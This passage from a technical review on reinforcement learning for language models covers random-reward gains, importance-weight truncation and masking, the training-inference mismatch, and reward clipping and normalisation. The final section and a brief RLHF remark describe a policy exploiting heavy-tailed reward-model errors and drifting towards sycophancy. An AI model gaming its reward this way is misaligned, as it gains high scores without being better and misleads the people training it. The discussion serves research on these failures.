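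Chen and colleagues propose that a model's strength determines whether it gains from random rewards. If n of the G responses to a prompt are correct, accurate rewards would give the correct ones a total of n(G − n)/G above the group's mean reward. They define the damage from random rewards as the part of this total that the correct responses lose. The expected damage is the whole total, which for 16 responses is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. The expected damage is therefore smaller for a strong model, and its accuracy should fluctuate less during training, as they observed.

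But the expected damage equals the entire original signal, so correct responses get no net advantage on average, however strong the model is. The formula also gives the same damage for two correct responses as for 14, although Chen and colleagues add that the makeup of the damage is more favourable for stronger models. Their account can explain why random rewards harm strong models less, but it doesn't explain why those models improve.

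### Memorised answers

Another explanation is contamination, meaning the model saw the test problems and their answers during its original training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in Qwen2.5. They then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards produced sustained gains on those problems, but random rewards did not.

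Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, altered the model's internal activity to look for memorised answers. They found that the middle layers seem to retrieve these answers and the later layers seem to adapt to them. They treat a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But the model might also have improved because it reasoned better or formatted its answer properly, so their method comes close to assuming the conclusion.

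Results from Shao and colleagues give some support to the contamination explanation. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but most of the gain from uninformative rewards disappeared on AIME 2025, whose questions date from after the model's training data. True rewards still had a clear advantage there. The newer contest may also have been less familiar in style, so memorised answers aren't the only possible explanation for the smaller gains.

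The contamination and clipping explanations can both be true, because clipping bias is a proposed mechanism by which training could strengthen contaminated answers. If the model's most likely response is a memorised answer, a clip that favours likely responses would help to make that answer even more likely.

Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the cause, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained from random rewards while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may be contaminated, gained much less. But they also say that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. Their comparison suggests that contamination isn't enough to produce a gain, but it doesn't show that a gain can occur without it.

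A prompt can raise a model's score almost as much as training on random rewards. When Shao and colleagues put a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text before each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose 19.4 points without any training, from 49.4% to 68.8%. Random rewards raised it 21.4 points. Other irrelevant prompts didn't always help. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that reinforcement learning should at least beat a well-chosen prompt before anyone credits it with improving reasoning. By that standard, much of the gain from random rewards may just make up for a poor starting prompt.

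### Identical data, different gains

Mao and colleagues avoided the leaked benchmarks by generating their own arithmetic word problems. They used two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one saved at the end of its main pre-training and the other after 5 billion more tokens of curated data. Each version wrote a set of responses, and a coin flip decided every reward. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets. Within each set, both versions got the same responses and rewards, in 16 matched pairs of runs.

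| Who wrote the responses | Learner | Starting accuracy | Mean gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of responses. The number of correct responses that happened to be rewarded can't explain this, because it was the same for both learners. Both learners also gained more from the later version's responses, which fits Chen and colleagues' emphasis on response quality.

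The best scores are a poor guide to the typical run. In one run, the later version rose from 13.5% to 80.0% on the earlier version's responses, but the mean gain in that group was only 4.5 points. In a separate test of 12 checkpoints from the curated phase, where each model generated its own responses, the mean effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points on average. A claim that random rewards do or don't work for a model family can therefore depend on which checkpoint the researchers used.

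Another experiment makes it unlikely that memorised answers explain all the gains. Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. The best run improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When the entire prompt was random, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no question whose answer it could recall, so the training must have strengthened something that the instruction alone brings out. They acknowledge that this could be superficial, such as a more reliable way of generating answers. The curated data also included similar school problems, so the model already knew the general procedure.

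None of this shows whether the clip was needed, because the matched experiment varied the learner and kept the training algorithm the same. The clip could have contributed to the difference between the learners, since two models assign different probabilities to the same response and the clip can discard different tokens for each.

### What a better test would need

The evidence for the clip's effect on entropy is strong. Park and colleagues isolated it using matched updates, and separate training runs by Park and by Chen both showed that the usual clip lowers entropy under random rewards. The clip therefore favours what a model already does, but only in the sense that it concentrates probability on likely tokens. This doesn't mean that the clip makes the model more accurate, and the unclipped gains show that random rewards can improve accuracy without it.

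The clip may still make such gains more frequent in models with a useful habit. Testing this would require many seeds, new problems and the same number of updates in every run. It would also require a stable way to remove the clip's bias, since switching the clip off can make the gradients explode. CISPO would be a good candidate because it keeps a token's gradient whether or not the coin flip rewarded the response, so the two cases still cancel on average.

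None of these experiments used RLHF, where the same test would be useful. When a reward model barely distinguishes two responses, its scores are partly noise, and the clip may pull the policy towards its most likely response. This could preserve a good habit, such as asking for clarification, or a bad one, such as agreeing with whatever the user says.

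## What is lost when importance weights are truncated or masked?

Limiting importance weights introduces an error separate from the ratio clip's error. When the limit is a cap, this error has an exact formula.

### What a cap removes

Let w = π(a)/μ(a) be the weight of an action a, where μ is the rollout policy and π is the policy in training. The action can be a single token or a whole response. Let f(a) be the quantity to average, such as a reward or a gradient. Averaging w f over samples from μ gives the average of f under π. Any weight is the sum of a capped part and an excess:

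w = min(w, C) + max(w − C, 0)

A trainer that truncates at C keeps only the capped part, so its estimate changes by

−E[ max(w − C, 0) f ]

where E averages over samples from μ.

Suppose μ picks a rare action 1% of the time, π picks it 50% of the time, and it alone pays 1. The true average reward under π is 0.5, and the rare action's weight is 50. With a cap of 2, the estimate is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. The missing 0.48 is 0.01 × 48, as the formula requires. Masking loses the whole weight and not just the excess, so it gives an estimate of 0. (The exact weight has its own problem: the estimate from one sample has a standard deviation of about 5, ten times the value it estimates.)

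A cap can also create a gradient where there should be none. If both actions in the example have an advantage of +1, the update should favor neither. With exact weights, the rare action pushes its own logit up by 0.25 and the common action pushes it down by the same amount, so the two cancel. The cap shrinks the upward push to 0.01, so the update makes the rare action less likely even though both advantages are equal. If both advantages are −1, the capped update makes the rare action more likely.

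Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of error drift. Uncorrected drift pulls the policy towards the rollout policy where the expected advantage is positive and pushes it away where it is negative. Exact importance weights cancel this drift, but truncating them on rare tokens brings part of it back.

### V-trace and ACER

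Researchers dealt with this bias before they used reinforcement learning to train language models. IMPALA, a system DeepMind published in 2018, trained game-playing agents on data from many machines, each running a slightly outdated copy of the policy. Its correction, V-trace, caps the importance weights used to learn a value function, which predicts future reward.

Learning stops when the weighted prediction errors average zero. With a cap of 1 and a predicted value V, the example gives

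0.01 × 1 × (1 − V) + 0.50 × (0 − V) = 0

The 0.50 is the common action's probability under μ times its weight, which is below the cap. The solution is V = 0.01/0.51, or about 0.02. In general, V-trace converges to the value of a policy whose probabilities are proportional to

min(ρ̄ μ(a), π(a))

where ρ̄ is the cap. At ρ̄ = 1 the rare action counts as about 2%, although π picks it half the time. V-trace is therefore evaluating a third policy, one that lies between μ and π and in this case is very close to μ. Raising ρ̄ to 2 brings the rare action only to about 4%, and π itself comes back only at ρ̄ = 50.

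ACER, a slightly earlier algorithm, is designed to restore what the cap removes. It adds a second term that averages over the current policy's probabilities, weighting each action by max(1 − C/w, 0). For the rare action with C = 2, this factor is 0.96, so the second term contributes 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48. This is exactly the missing amount, and neither term has a weight above C.

The second term needs a reward for actions that the rollout policy may not have sampled, so ACER uses a learned prediction. If the prediction for the rare action is 0.3 instead of 1, the total is 0.16. This is much better than 0.02, but the remaining error comes from the prediction, which is trained on little data about rare actions. The approach also suits a game with a dozen moves better than a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, and GRPO has no network to make these predictions.

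### Where the mismatch comes from

In language model training, the weights also have to correct for the training-inference mismatch, where the engine that samples text and the engine that computes gradients assign different probabilities to the same token despite having the same parameters. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM, a fast sampling engine, with FSDP, which computes gradients, and found that for certain tokens one gave a probability of 1 and the other 0.

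The usual cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The two engines add in different orders, and sampling in a lower-precision format makes the difference larger. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to different experts, which changes every later calculation.

When the sampler uses older parameters than the trainer, the importance weight reflects real changes in the policy as well as numerical differences between the two. Li, Zhou and Lan separated these sources by computing each token's probability a third time, with the sampler's parameters but the trainer's arithmetic. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. With an 8-bit sampler, the numerical discrepancy stayed near 0.02 in log-probability per token for all 40 steps. With a sampler that kept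 its initial parameters, the discrepancy from policy changes grew by two orders of magnitude.

The information a cap removes depends on why the weights are large. If the cause is rounding, the tokens above the cap are those on which the engines happened to disagree. If the cause is lag, many of them are tokens that the model has learned to use more often, and the cap works against that learning.

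### Why the weights are volatile for uncertain tokens

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive an identity that shows which tokens get extreme weights. Let p be the token's probability in the training engine, and let d be the difference between the two engines' log-odds, where log-odds means log(p/(1 − p)). Then

w − 1 = (1 − p)(eᵈ − 1)

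A given disagreement between the engines appears almost in full in the weight of a rare token but barely changes the weight of a confident one. If the engines disagree by a factor of 2 in the odds, a token with p = 0.01 gets a weight of 1.99, while one with p = 0.99 gets 1.01. Measurements on a mixture-of-experts model showed that d hardly depended on confidence, as its spread changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied over six orders of magnitude.

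The factor 1 − p is already 0.7 for a token with probability 0.3, so the volatile tokens include any that the model was unsure about, not only the very rare ones. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove a bound with the same factor in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*. They also show that a rare token is more likely to be sampled when the inference engine has overestimated its probability, so sampled rare tokens tend to have weights below 1.

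Exact weighting balances these many small weights with a few very large ones. An upper cap reduces only the large ones, which leaves the rare tokens with too little total weight. But the large weights also cause most of the noise. In a mixture-of-experts model they trained, Yu and colleagues found that tokens with weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance.

### Weights for whole responses

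The exact weight of a response is the product of its token weights. For a thousand tokens, that product is about 21,000 if every weight is 1.01 and about 0.00004 if every weight is 0.99. In practice, the token-level errors partly cancel, but the total can still be large. Li, Zhou and Lan found that with the 8-bit sampler, the combined difference in log-probability on long responses was 8.9, a factor of about 7,000.

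Li and Liu explain in an analysis of off-policy training that whole-response weights have no bias, but their variance can grow as (1 + χ²)ᵀ, where T is the response length in tokens and χ² measures how uneven the token weights are. If χ² is only 0.001, this factor is about 3,000 at 8,000 tokens.

Token weights avoid the explosion, but they correct only the choice of each token given the text before it, not how often π would have produced that text. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues on the Qwen team, 2025) justifies them as a first-order approximation, which replaces the product of the weights with 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. For a thousand tokens, each with a weight of 1.01, the approximation gives 11, while the product is about 21,000. The approximation is therefore accurate only when both the engine mismatch and the lag are small.

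### Truncating and masking at each level

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) proposed limits on the whole response's weight in *When Speed Kills Stability*. AntGroup (2025) introduced IcePop, which masks individual tokens whose weights fall outside an interval. The Chinese model GLM 5 reportedly uses it. The table shows how these rules treat a 1,000-token response in which one token has an unusual weight and the other 999 have a weight of exactly 1. The upper limit is 2 for every rule, and token masking also has a lower limit of 0.5.

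| Rule | Unusual token at 10 | Other 999 tokens | Unusual token at 0.1 | Other 999 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact token weights | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Token truncation | 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Response truncation | 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Response masking | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

When the whole response gets a single weight, a disagreement on one token changes the weight of the other 999, on which the engines agreed. The product of the token weights is the correct weight in theory, but using it means that one numerical discrepancy can discard a good solution. A variant in verl uses the geometric mean of the token weights to decide what to mask. In this example that mean is 1.002, so the variant would keep the response.

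Response-level limits also discard a larger share of the weight of long responses. Suppose each token's log-weight has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.022. The standard deviation of the whole response's log-weight is then about 0.5 for 500 tokens and 2 for 8,000 tokens. If the errors are normally distributed and the exact weights average 1, masking responses with weights above 3 keeps 97% of the total weight of the short responses but only 33% for the long ones. Truncating weights at 3 keeps over 99% for the short responses and 51% for the long ones. In training on reasoning, long responses are often attempts at hard problems, so the loss probably falls more heavily on those problems.

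Masking always discards more weight than truncation at the same limit, but it may still be the better choice. When one engine gives a token a probability near 1 and the other gives it a probability near 0, the ratio probably reflects an error in one of them. Dropping the token may then be better than giving it twice the normal weight. KPop, a related rule, masks a token when the KL divergence between the engines' probabilities is too large. Like DPPO, it allows large ratios on rare tokens.

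### Truncation compared with no correction

The experiments below all used rewards from checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. None covers RLHF.

Yao, Liu and colleagues proposed token truncation to remedy the mismatch, using Qwen2.5-32B for their comparison. Within three weeks, developers had added the method to several open-source training libraries. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the later paper on the method, reports that it improved training in the standard 16-bit format and, with faster 8-bit sampling, kept final performance at the level of 16-bit sampling.

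Zheng, Lin and colleagues tested the correction on a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, sampling in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit. They made one update per batch and capped each token's importance weight at 5. Training was stable with the importance weights, but without them it collapsed quickly and entropy fell sharply.

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports similar support from a smaller model. Its uncorrected run on Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed at around step 300. Of the several kinds of importance weight it tested, only token truncation, with a cap of 2, prevented the collapse. Most of the others delayed it but then failed more completely than the uncorrected run.

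Truncation was less successful in the stability test on 1,460 solvable MATH problems. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced this test, and the DPPO study later used it. GRPO without a correction peaked at 73% training accuracy in one software framework and 84% in another before it collapsed. Token truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but both runs still collapsed. Masking whole responses was the only correction that stayed stable in the usual 16-bit format, but training was slow.

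These results show that a capped correction is usually better than none. They provide little evidence about the effect of the cap itself, because switching off the correction removes the useful part of the weights along with the excess.

### Truncation compared with exact weights

A few experiments isolate the effect of the cap. In the DPPO study, Qi and colleagues ran the stability test with exact and truncated weights, for both a plain policy gradient and MiniRL, the PPO variant that clips against recalculated probabilities. All four runs collapsed, but the truncated versions collapsed sooner and performed much worse.

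This is consistent with the earlier result from the same test. Truncation did better than no correction in one study and worse than exact correction in the other, as expected if it restores only part of the signal.

Qi and colleagues suggest that the cap is harmful because it reduces the influence of rare tokens, whose weights vary most. They didn't test this, as they could have by, for example, capping only the common tokens. The weights in these runs also included changes from up to four updates per batch, so the cap may have weakened the push against bad-response tokens that had become more likely, as happened when Karaman and colleagues allowed no weight above 1. Either mechanism could make a truncated run fail early.

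Yu and colleagues compared the methods more broadly. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level word problems from GSM8K and averaged accuracy over five mathematics tests and three training runs.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token weights | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
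| Token truncation | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Response truncation | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| Response masking | 31.2% | 36.1% | 68.7% |
| Calibrated weights | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Truncation did worse than exact weights on the first model and slightly better on the other two. The differences are small, and the truncated runs on the first model varied by about 2.5 points, so these results don't show that truncation is worse in general. Masking single tokens did better than truncating them on two models and about the same on the third, which supports the view that the most extreme weights are mostly errors. But IcePop also masks tokens with very low weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of masking high ones.

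### A cap that tightens with confidence

The last row of the table is Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling. It applies one limit to the disagreement in log-odds instead of to the ratio, which gives the weight

min(w, 1 + λ(1 − p))

With the paper's setting of λ = 2.3, the cap is 3.28 for a token with probability 0.01, 2.15 at 0.5 and 1.23 at 0.9. It is looser than a fixed cap of 2 for tokens with probability below about 0.57 and tighter for those above. The method had the best average on all three models, but led IcePop by less than one point each time.

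In ablations on the smallest model, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated 4.3% of tokens and the calibrated cap truncated 3.8%, but average accuracy was 8.9% with the fixed cap and 34.8% with the calibrated one. Yu and colleagues conclude that the same amount of truncation does far more harm when it falls on low-confidence tokens. However, they matched the number of truncated tokens, not the weight removed. Truncating a confident token removes very little weight, so the fixed cap probably also removed much more of it. The result is better evidence that the share of truncated tokens, like the clip fraction, is a poor measure of the harm.

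Truncating confident tokens can also do harm. As p approaches 1, the calibrated cap approaches 1 and starts to act on rounding errors. Yu and colleagues prevent this by keeping the factor 1 − p at or above 0.005. Without that floor, many tiny cuts in the same direction lowered average accuracy to 29.0%, which was worse than with no correction.

Small weights also matter. When the researchers also raised very low weights to at least (1 + p)/2, accuracy fell to 6.0%. A token gets a low weight when the inference engine samples it more often than the training engine would, so raising that weight gives an overrepresented token more influence. Karaman and colleagues saw a similar failure in incorrect responses when they set a minimum weight of 1.

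Li, Xu and colleagues remove the rarest tokens from the vocabulary during both sampling and training. This conflicts less than it seems to with protecting low-confidence tokens, because the threshold is extremely low. They remove a token only if its probability is below about 2.3 millionths of the most likely token's, so a token with probability 0.001 stays.

They tested the method on Qwen3-14B-Base with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The uncorrected run collapsed early, while pruning kept the mismatch stable. Pruning combined with masking scored best on AIME 2025, about 27% above the uncorrected run's peak. Their comparison with truncation is hard to interpret because they report a truncation threshold of 0.2. Most weights are close to 1, so if this was a plain cap, it would have applied to nearly every token and left almost no correction.

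### Removing the mismatch itself

If the two engines agreed, every weight from the mismatch would be 1 and a cap would discard nothing. Qi, Liu and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. BF16 uses 8 bits for the range of a number and 7 for its precision, so the next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. An older format, FP16, uses 5 bits for range and 10 for precision, so its next number is 1.00098. BF16 became standard because its wide range keeps very small gradients from rounding to zero. To avoid this rounding, FP16 needs loss scaling, which multiplies the loss by a large number before gradients are computed and then divides the gradients by the same number.

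Switching both engines to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. In the stability test, a plain policy gradient with exact response weights then reached 99% training accuracy and 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 95% and 34% for the best BF16 method. The differences between the algorithms nearly disappeared. FP16 also helped on a 14-billion-parameter model and on a mixture-of-experts model.

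Reducing the mismatch between the training and inference engines has another benefit that importance weights can't provide. The weights help the trainer improve the policy as the training engine computes it, but users get responses from an inference engine. If the engines disagree, the best parameters for one may not be the best for the other.

Other groups had less success with FP16. It raised average scores in Yu and colleagues' experiments by less than 0.3 points over the uncorrected runs on all three models. These were mixture-of-experts models, and higher precision doesn't guarantee that both engines choose the same experts. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B-Base, which is not a mixture-of-experts model, collapsed in FP16 much as it had in BF16.

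Zhang and colleagues argue that the mismatch grows because of how training moves the parameters. Cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed it, although the engines' arithmetic hadn't changed. They reject the explanation that the slower run would just collapse later, at around step 3,000 instead of 300, because it progressed unevenly, with a sudden surge at about step 1,500. A run that continued well past step 3,000 would be stronger evidence.

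Their remedy is to start with the higher rate and halve it at regular intervals. They base the interval on when response length surges, which happened early in training, well before the collapse, when length roughly tripled within a few steps. An interval about 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge worked on both the 4B and the 8B model. On the 4B model, where the surge came near step 110, intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, but 250 steps only delayed the collapse. The schedule also stabilized the run with token masking, and it improved accuracy when they combined it with truncation.

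Router replay, which makes both engines use the same experts, also reduces the mismatch, but it changes the policy the trainer is improving. Zheng, Lin and colleagues found that it brought no gain with one update per batch, and that even with router replay, training collapsed if they removed the importance weights.

### Conditions that could reverse the result

The source of the mismatch can change which correction works best. Li, Zhou and Lan tested this on Qwen3-0.6B with two samplers, one that used 8-bit arithmetic and one that kept its initial parameters for the whole run. They compared truncated weights with score centering, which subtracts the average gradient of log π over the tokens that the sampler could have chosen at each position. Like ACER's correction, score centering uses the probabilities of many tokens instead of only the sampled one, but it doesn't need predicted rewards.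 The table gives accuracy on Countdown after 40 steps. Training without a mismatch reached 46.5%.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights, cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Truncated weights recovered most of the loss from rounding but less than half of the loss from lag. On the larger Qwen3-1.7B, whose policy moved faster, they stopped working at step 11, when the effective sample size (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread) fell below one half. Many weights were then far from 1, and the cap was removing part of what the model had learned. A cap that seems harmless in tests on fresh data could therefore be damaging when a team reuses old data.

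Lag may also explain why token truncation prevented collapse for Zhang and colleagues, who made one update per batch, but not for Qi, Liu and colleagues, who made four. In the second study, the truncated weight covered only the difference between the engines, and GRPO's ratio clip handled the policy's movement between updates. The studies also used different models and caps, so the number of updates is only one possible explanation.

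The problem may not show up in short runs. The numerical discrepancy stayed constant over Li, Zhou and Lan's 40 steps, but Zhang and colleagues, as well as Qi, Liu and colleagues, saw the mismatch grow in longer runs before training collapsed. A cap of 2 or 5 that rarely applies at the start may truncate many more weights a few hundred steps later, when they have spread out.

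## What is lost when rewards are clipped or normalised, and what is gained?

Reward clipping changes the reward itself, while a cap on the importance weight changes how much a response counts. The clearest evidence of reward clipping's effects comes from video games, where researchers could compare agents trained on clipped scores with agents trained on unclipped ones.

### Atari agents with clipped rewards

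In 2015, DeepMind's DQN learned to play dozens of Atari games with a single set of training settings. Scores in these games differ widely. A point in Pong is worth 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. Larger rewards produce larger updates, so a step size that suits one game can be far too large or too small for another. DQN therefore clipped all rewards to between −1 and 1.

Most Atari games give rewards outside the range −1 to 1, so clipping to that range usually leaves only the sign. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) points out that the agent then learns to maximise how often it scores rather than how many points it gets. A ghost worth 1,600 points counts the same as a pellet worth 25. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a radical change to the agent's objective. The agents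 still played well, and *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because collecting many rewards, regardless of their size, happens to suit many Atari games.

Van Hasselt's group proposed a replacement called Pop-Art, which learns from the unclipped rewards. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns that the network is learning to predict, and trains the network on the normalised return (Y − μ)/σ. If h is the output of the network's earlier layers, the prediction in game points is σ(wh + b) + μ. When the mean and standard deviation change to μ′ and σ′, Pop-Art also changes the last layer:

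w′ = (σ/σ′) w and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

The prediction in points then stays exactly the same, so a change of scale doesn't disturb what the network has learned. All rewards in a game share one scale at any given time, so a ghost worth 1,600 points still counts 64 times as much as a pellet worth 25.

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared Double DQN, an improved version of DQN, with and without Pop-Art on 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent with clipped rewards did not favour ghosts over pellets, while the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly and move on to the next level, which earns many points at once. The agent with clipped rewards ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was safer and earned more over a whole game. Both agents gave little weight to rewards more than about a dozen seconds away,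 which may explain why the Pop-Art agent took the quick points.

| Game | Random play | Clipped rewards | Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Frostbite | 65 | 1,683 | 3,470 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

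Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference was 0.4 points in its favour, on a scale where 100% is the gap between random and human play. The mean difference was 34 points because scores on a few games improved so much.

In Star Gunner, the Pop-Art agent scored less than random play, so its low score probably reflects a failure to learn the game at all rather than a change of strategy. The comparison with DQN also doesn't isolate the effect of reward clipping, because DQN clips both rewards and prediction errors, and the Pop-Art version removed both clips.

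### What the Atari clip bought

Clipping made one step size workable across games. Without clipping, the typical gradient length varied by a factor of more than a million across 95% of the games. Clipping reduced that factor to just under ten thousand, and Pop-Art reduced it to below a hundred.

Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) showed how much this matters for a single agent when they trained one IMPALA agent on all 57 games at once in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. The table gives the agent's median score as a percentage of human performance.

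| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Removing the clip destroyed performance without normalisation, because games with large scores dominated the updates, but it made little difference once normalisation was used. Most of the clip's benefit therefore came from putting the games on a common scale, which doesn't require making different rewards equal. Clipping also doesn't fully solve the problem of scale, since Hessel and colleagues note that games with frequent rewards still produce larger returns than games with rare ones.

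Later Atari agents mostly chose a third option, a squashing function that compresses large values. According to *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021), this function did significantly better than Pop-Art, and several large agents adopted it, including Agent57.

### How clipping can reverse a preference

Suppose an agent has two possible actions. The cautious action always earns a reward of 0.5. The risky one earns 1 except in 1% of cases, when it earns −1,000.

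| Action | True average reward | Average after clipping to ±1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risky | −9.01 | 0.98 |

The cautious action is much better, but an agent with clipped rewards will learn to prefer the risky one, and more data won't correct this bias.

After clipping, the size of the loss no longer affects the choice. With true rewards and a loss of 1,000, the risky action is worth taking only if the disaster happens less than about 0.05% of the time. With clipped rewards, it looks worthwhile up to 25%, whether the loss is 1,000 or a million. Clipping also hides the size of large gains. An action that gives a reward of 100 one time in ten has a true average of 10, but its clipped average of 0.1 is below the cautious action's 0.5.

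### Hard clips and smoother limits

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), can bound a language model's rewards without a hard clip. It maps any score to a value between 0 and 1 and keeps the scores in order. Its logarithm, the log-sigmoid, levels off only for high scores and leaves very low scores almost unchanged.

| Raw score | Hard clip at ±5 | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 0.9997 | −0.0003 |
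| 6 | 5 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| −6 | −5 | 0.0025 | −6.00 |
| −60 | −5 | about 10⁻²⁶ | −60.00 |

Unlike the hard clip, the sigmoid keeps −6 and −60 in order, but their outputs differ by only about a hundredth as much as the outputs for 0 and 1. For still lower scores, even the order can be lost in practice. The sigmoids of −20 and −60 differ by about two billionths, so subtracting a baseline of 0.5 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives −0.5 for both.

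Every bounded transform also depends on the reward model's arbitrary zero point. Subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt removes this dependence, because both scores include the same constant and it cancels.

When a checking program gives a reward of either 0 or 1, clipping to a range that includes both values changes nothing, and any increasing transform still leaves just two values.

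### Group normalisation also hides severity

GRPO can erase the size of a bad outcome with no clip at all, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Take a group of 16 responses to one prompt, of which 15 earn a reward of 0 and one earns −d. The group's mean is −d/16, so the bad response is 15d/16 below the mean and each of the others is d/16 above it. The variance is

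[15 (d/16)² + (15d/16)²] / 16 = 15d²/256

and the standard deviation is d√15/16. Dividing gives the bad response an advantage of

−(15d/16) / (d√15/16) = −√15 ≈ −3.87

Suppose one response in a group of 16 scores d below the other 15, which all score the same. Subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation cancels d, so the low response gets an advantage of −3.87 whether it scored −1 or −1,000, and the other 15 get +0.26 each. Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by 15 instead of 16. The standard deviation is then d/4, and the low response's advantage is −3.75. In a group of G responses, that advantage is −√(G − 1) with the population standard deviation and −(G − 1)/√G with the sample standard deviation.

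The cancellation also works in the other direction. A response that scores 0.01 below 15 others with equal scores gets almost the same advantage as one that scores 1,000 below them. Trainers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters only when the rewards are nearly equal.

Pop-Art has the same kind of bound. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that a normalised return can't exceed √((1 − β)/β) in size, where β is the weight that the running averages give to the newest return. When β is 1/16, the bound is again √15. But unlike GRPO, which computes a new scale for every group, Pop-Art carries its scale over from one return to the next, so it can learn that one outcome is a thousand times worse than another.

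Clipping rewards before normalisation can preserve information when a group contains an extreme score. Suppose 14 responses earn 0, one earns −1 and one earns −1,000. Without clipping, the extreme score lowers the mean to about −63, so the response that earned −1 is above average.

| Reward | Advantage without a clip | Advantage with a clip at ±5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (14 responses) | +0.26 | +0.31 |
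| −1 | +0.25 | −0.51 |
| −1,000 | −3.87 | −3.80 |

Without the clip, training rewards the mildly bad response almost as much as the good ones. Clipping makes training discourage both bad responses. It only slightly reduces the size of the severe one's advantage, because normalisation would have hidden the severity anyway.

Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so it preserves differences in the size of rewards. In a group of 16 where the other 15 responses get a reward of 0, a single bad response gets an advantage of about −0.94 if its reward is −1 and about −938 if its reward is −1,000.

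### The heavy-tail argument for a ceiling

An Atari agent is supposed to maximise its score, but a very high score from a reward model may be an error that the policy can exploit. A KL penalty is the usual protection against this in RLHF.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail completely when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential. They write the reward model's score as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model, but their responses are no better than that model's.

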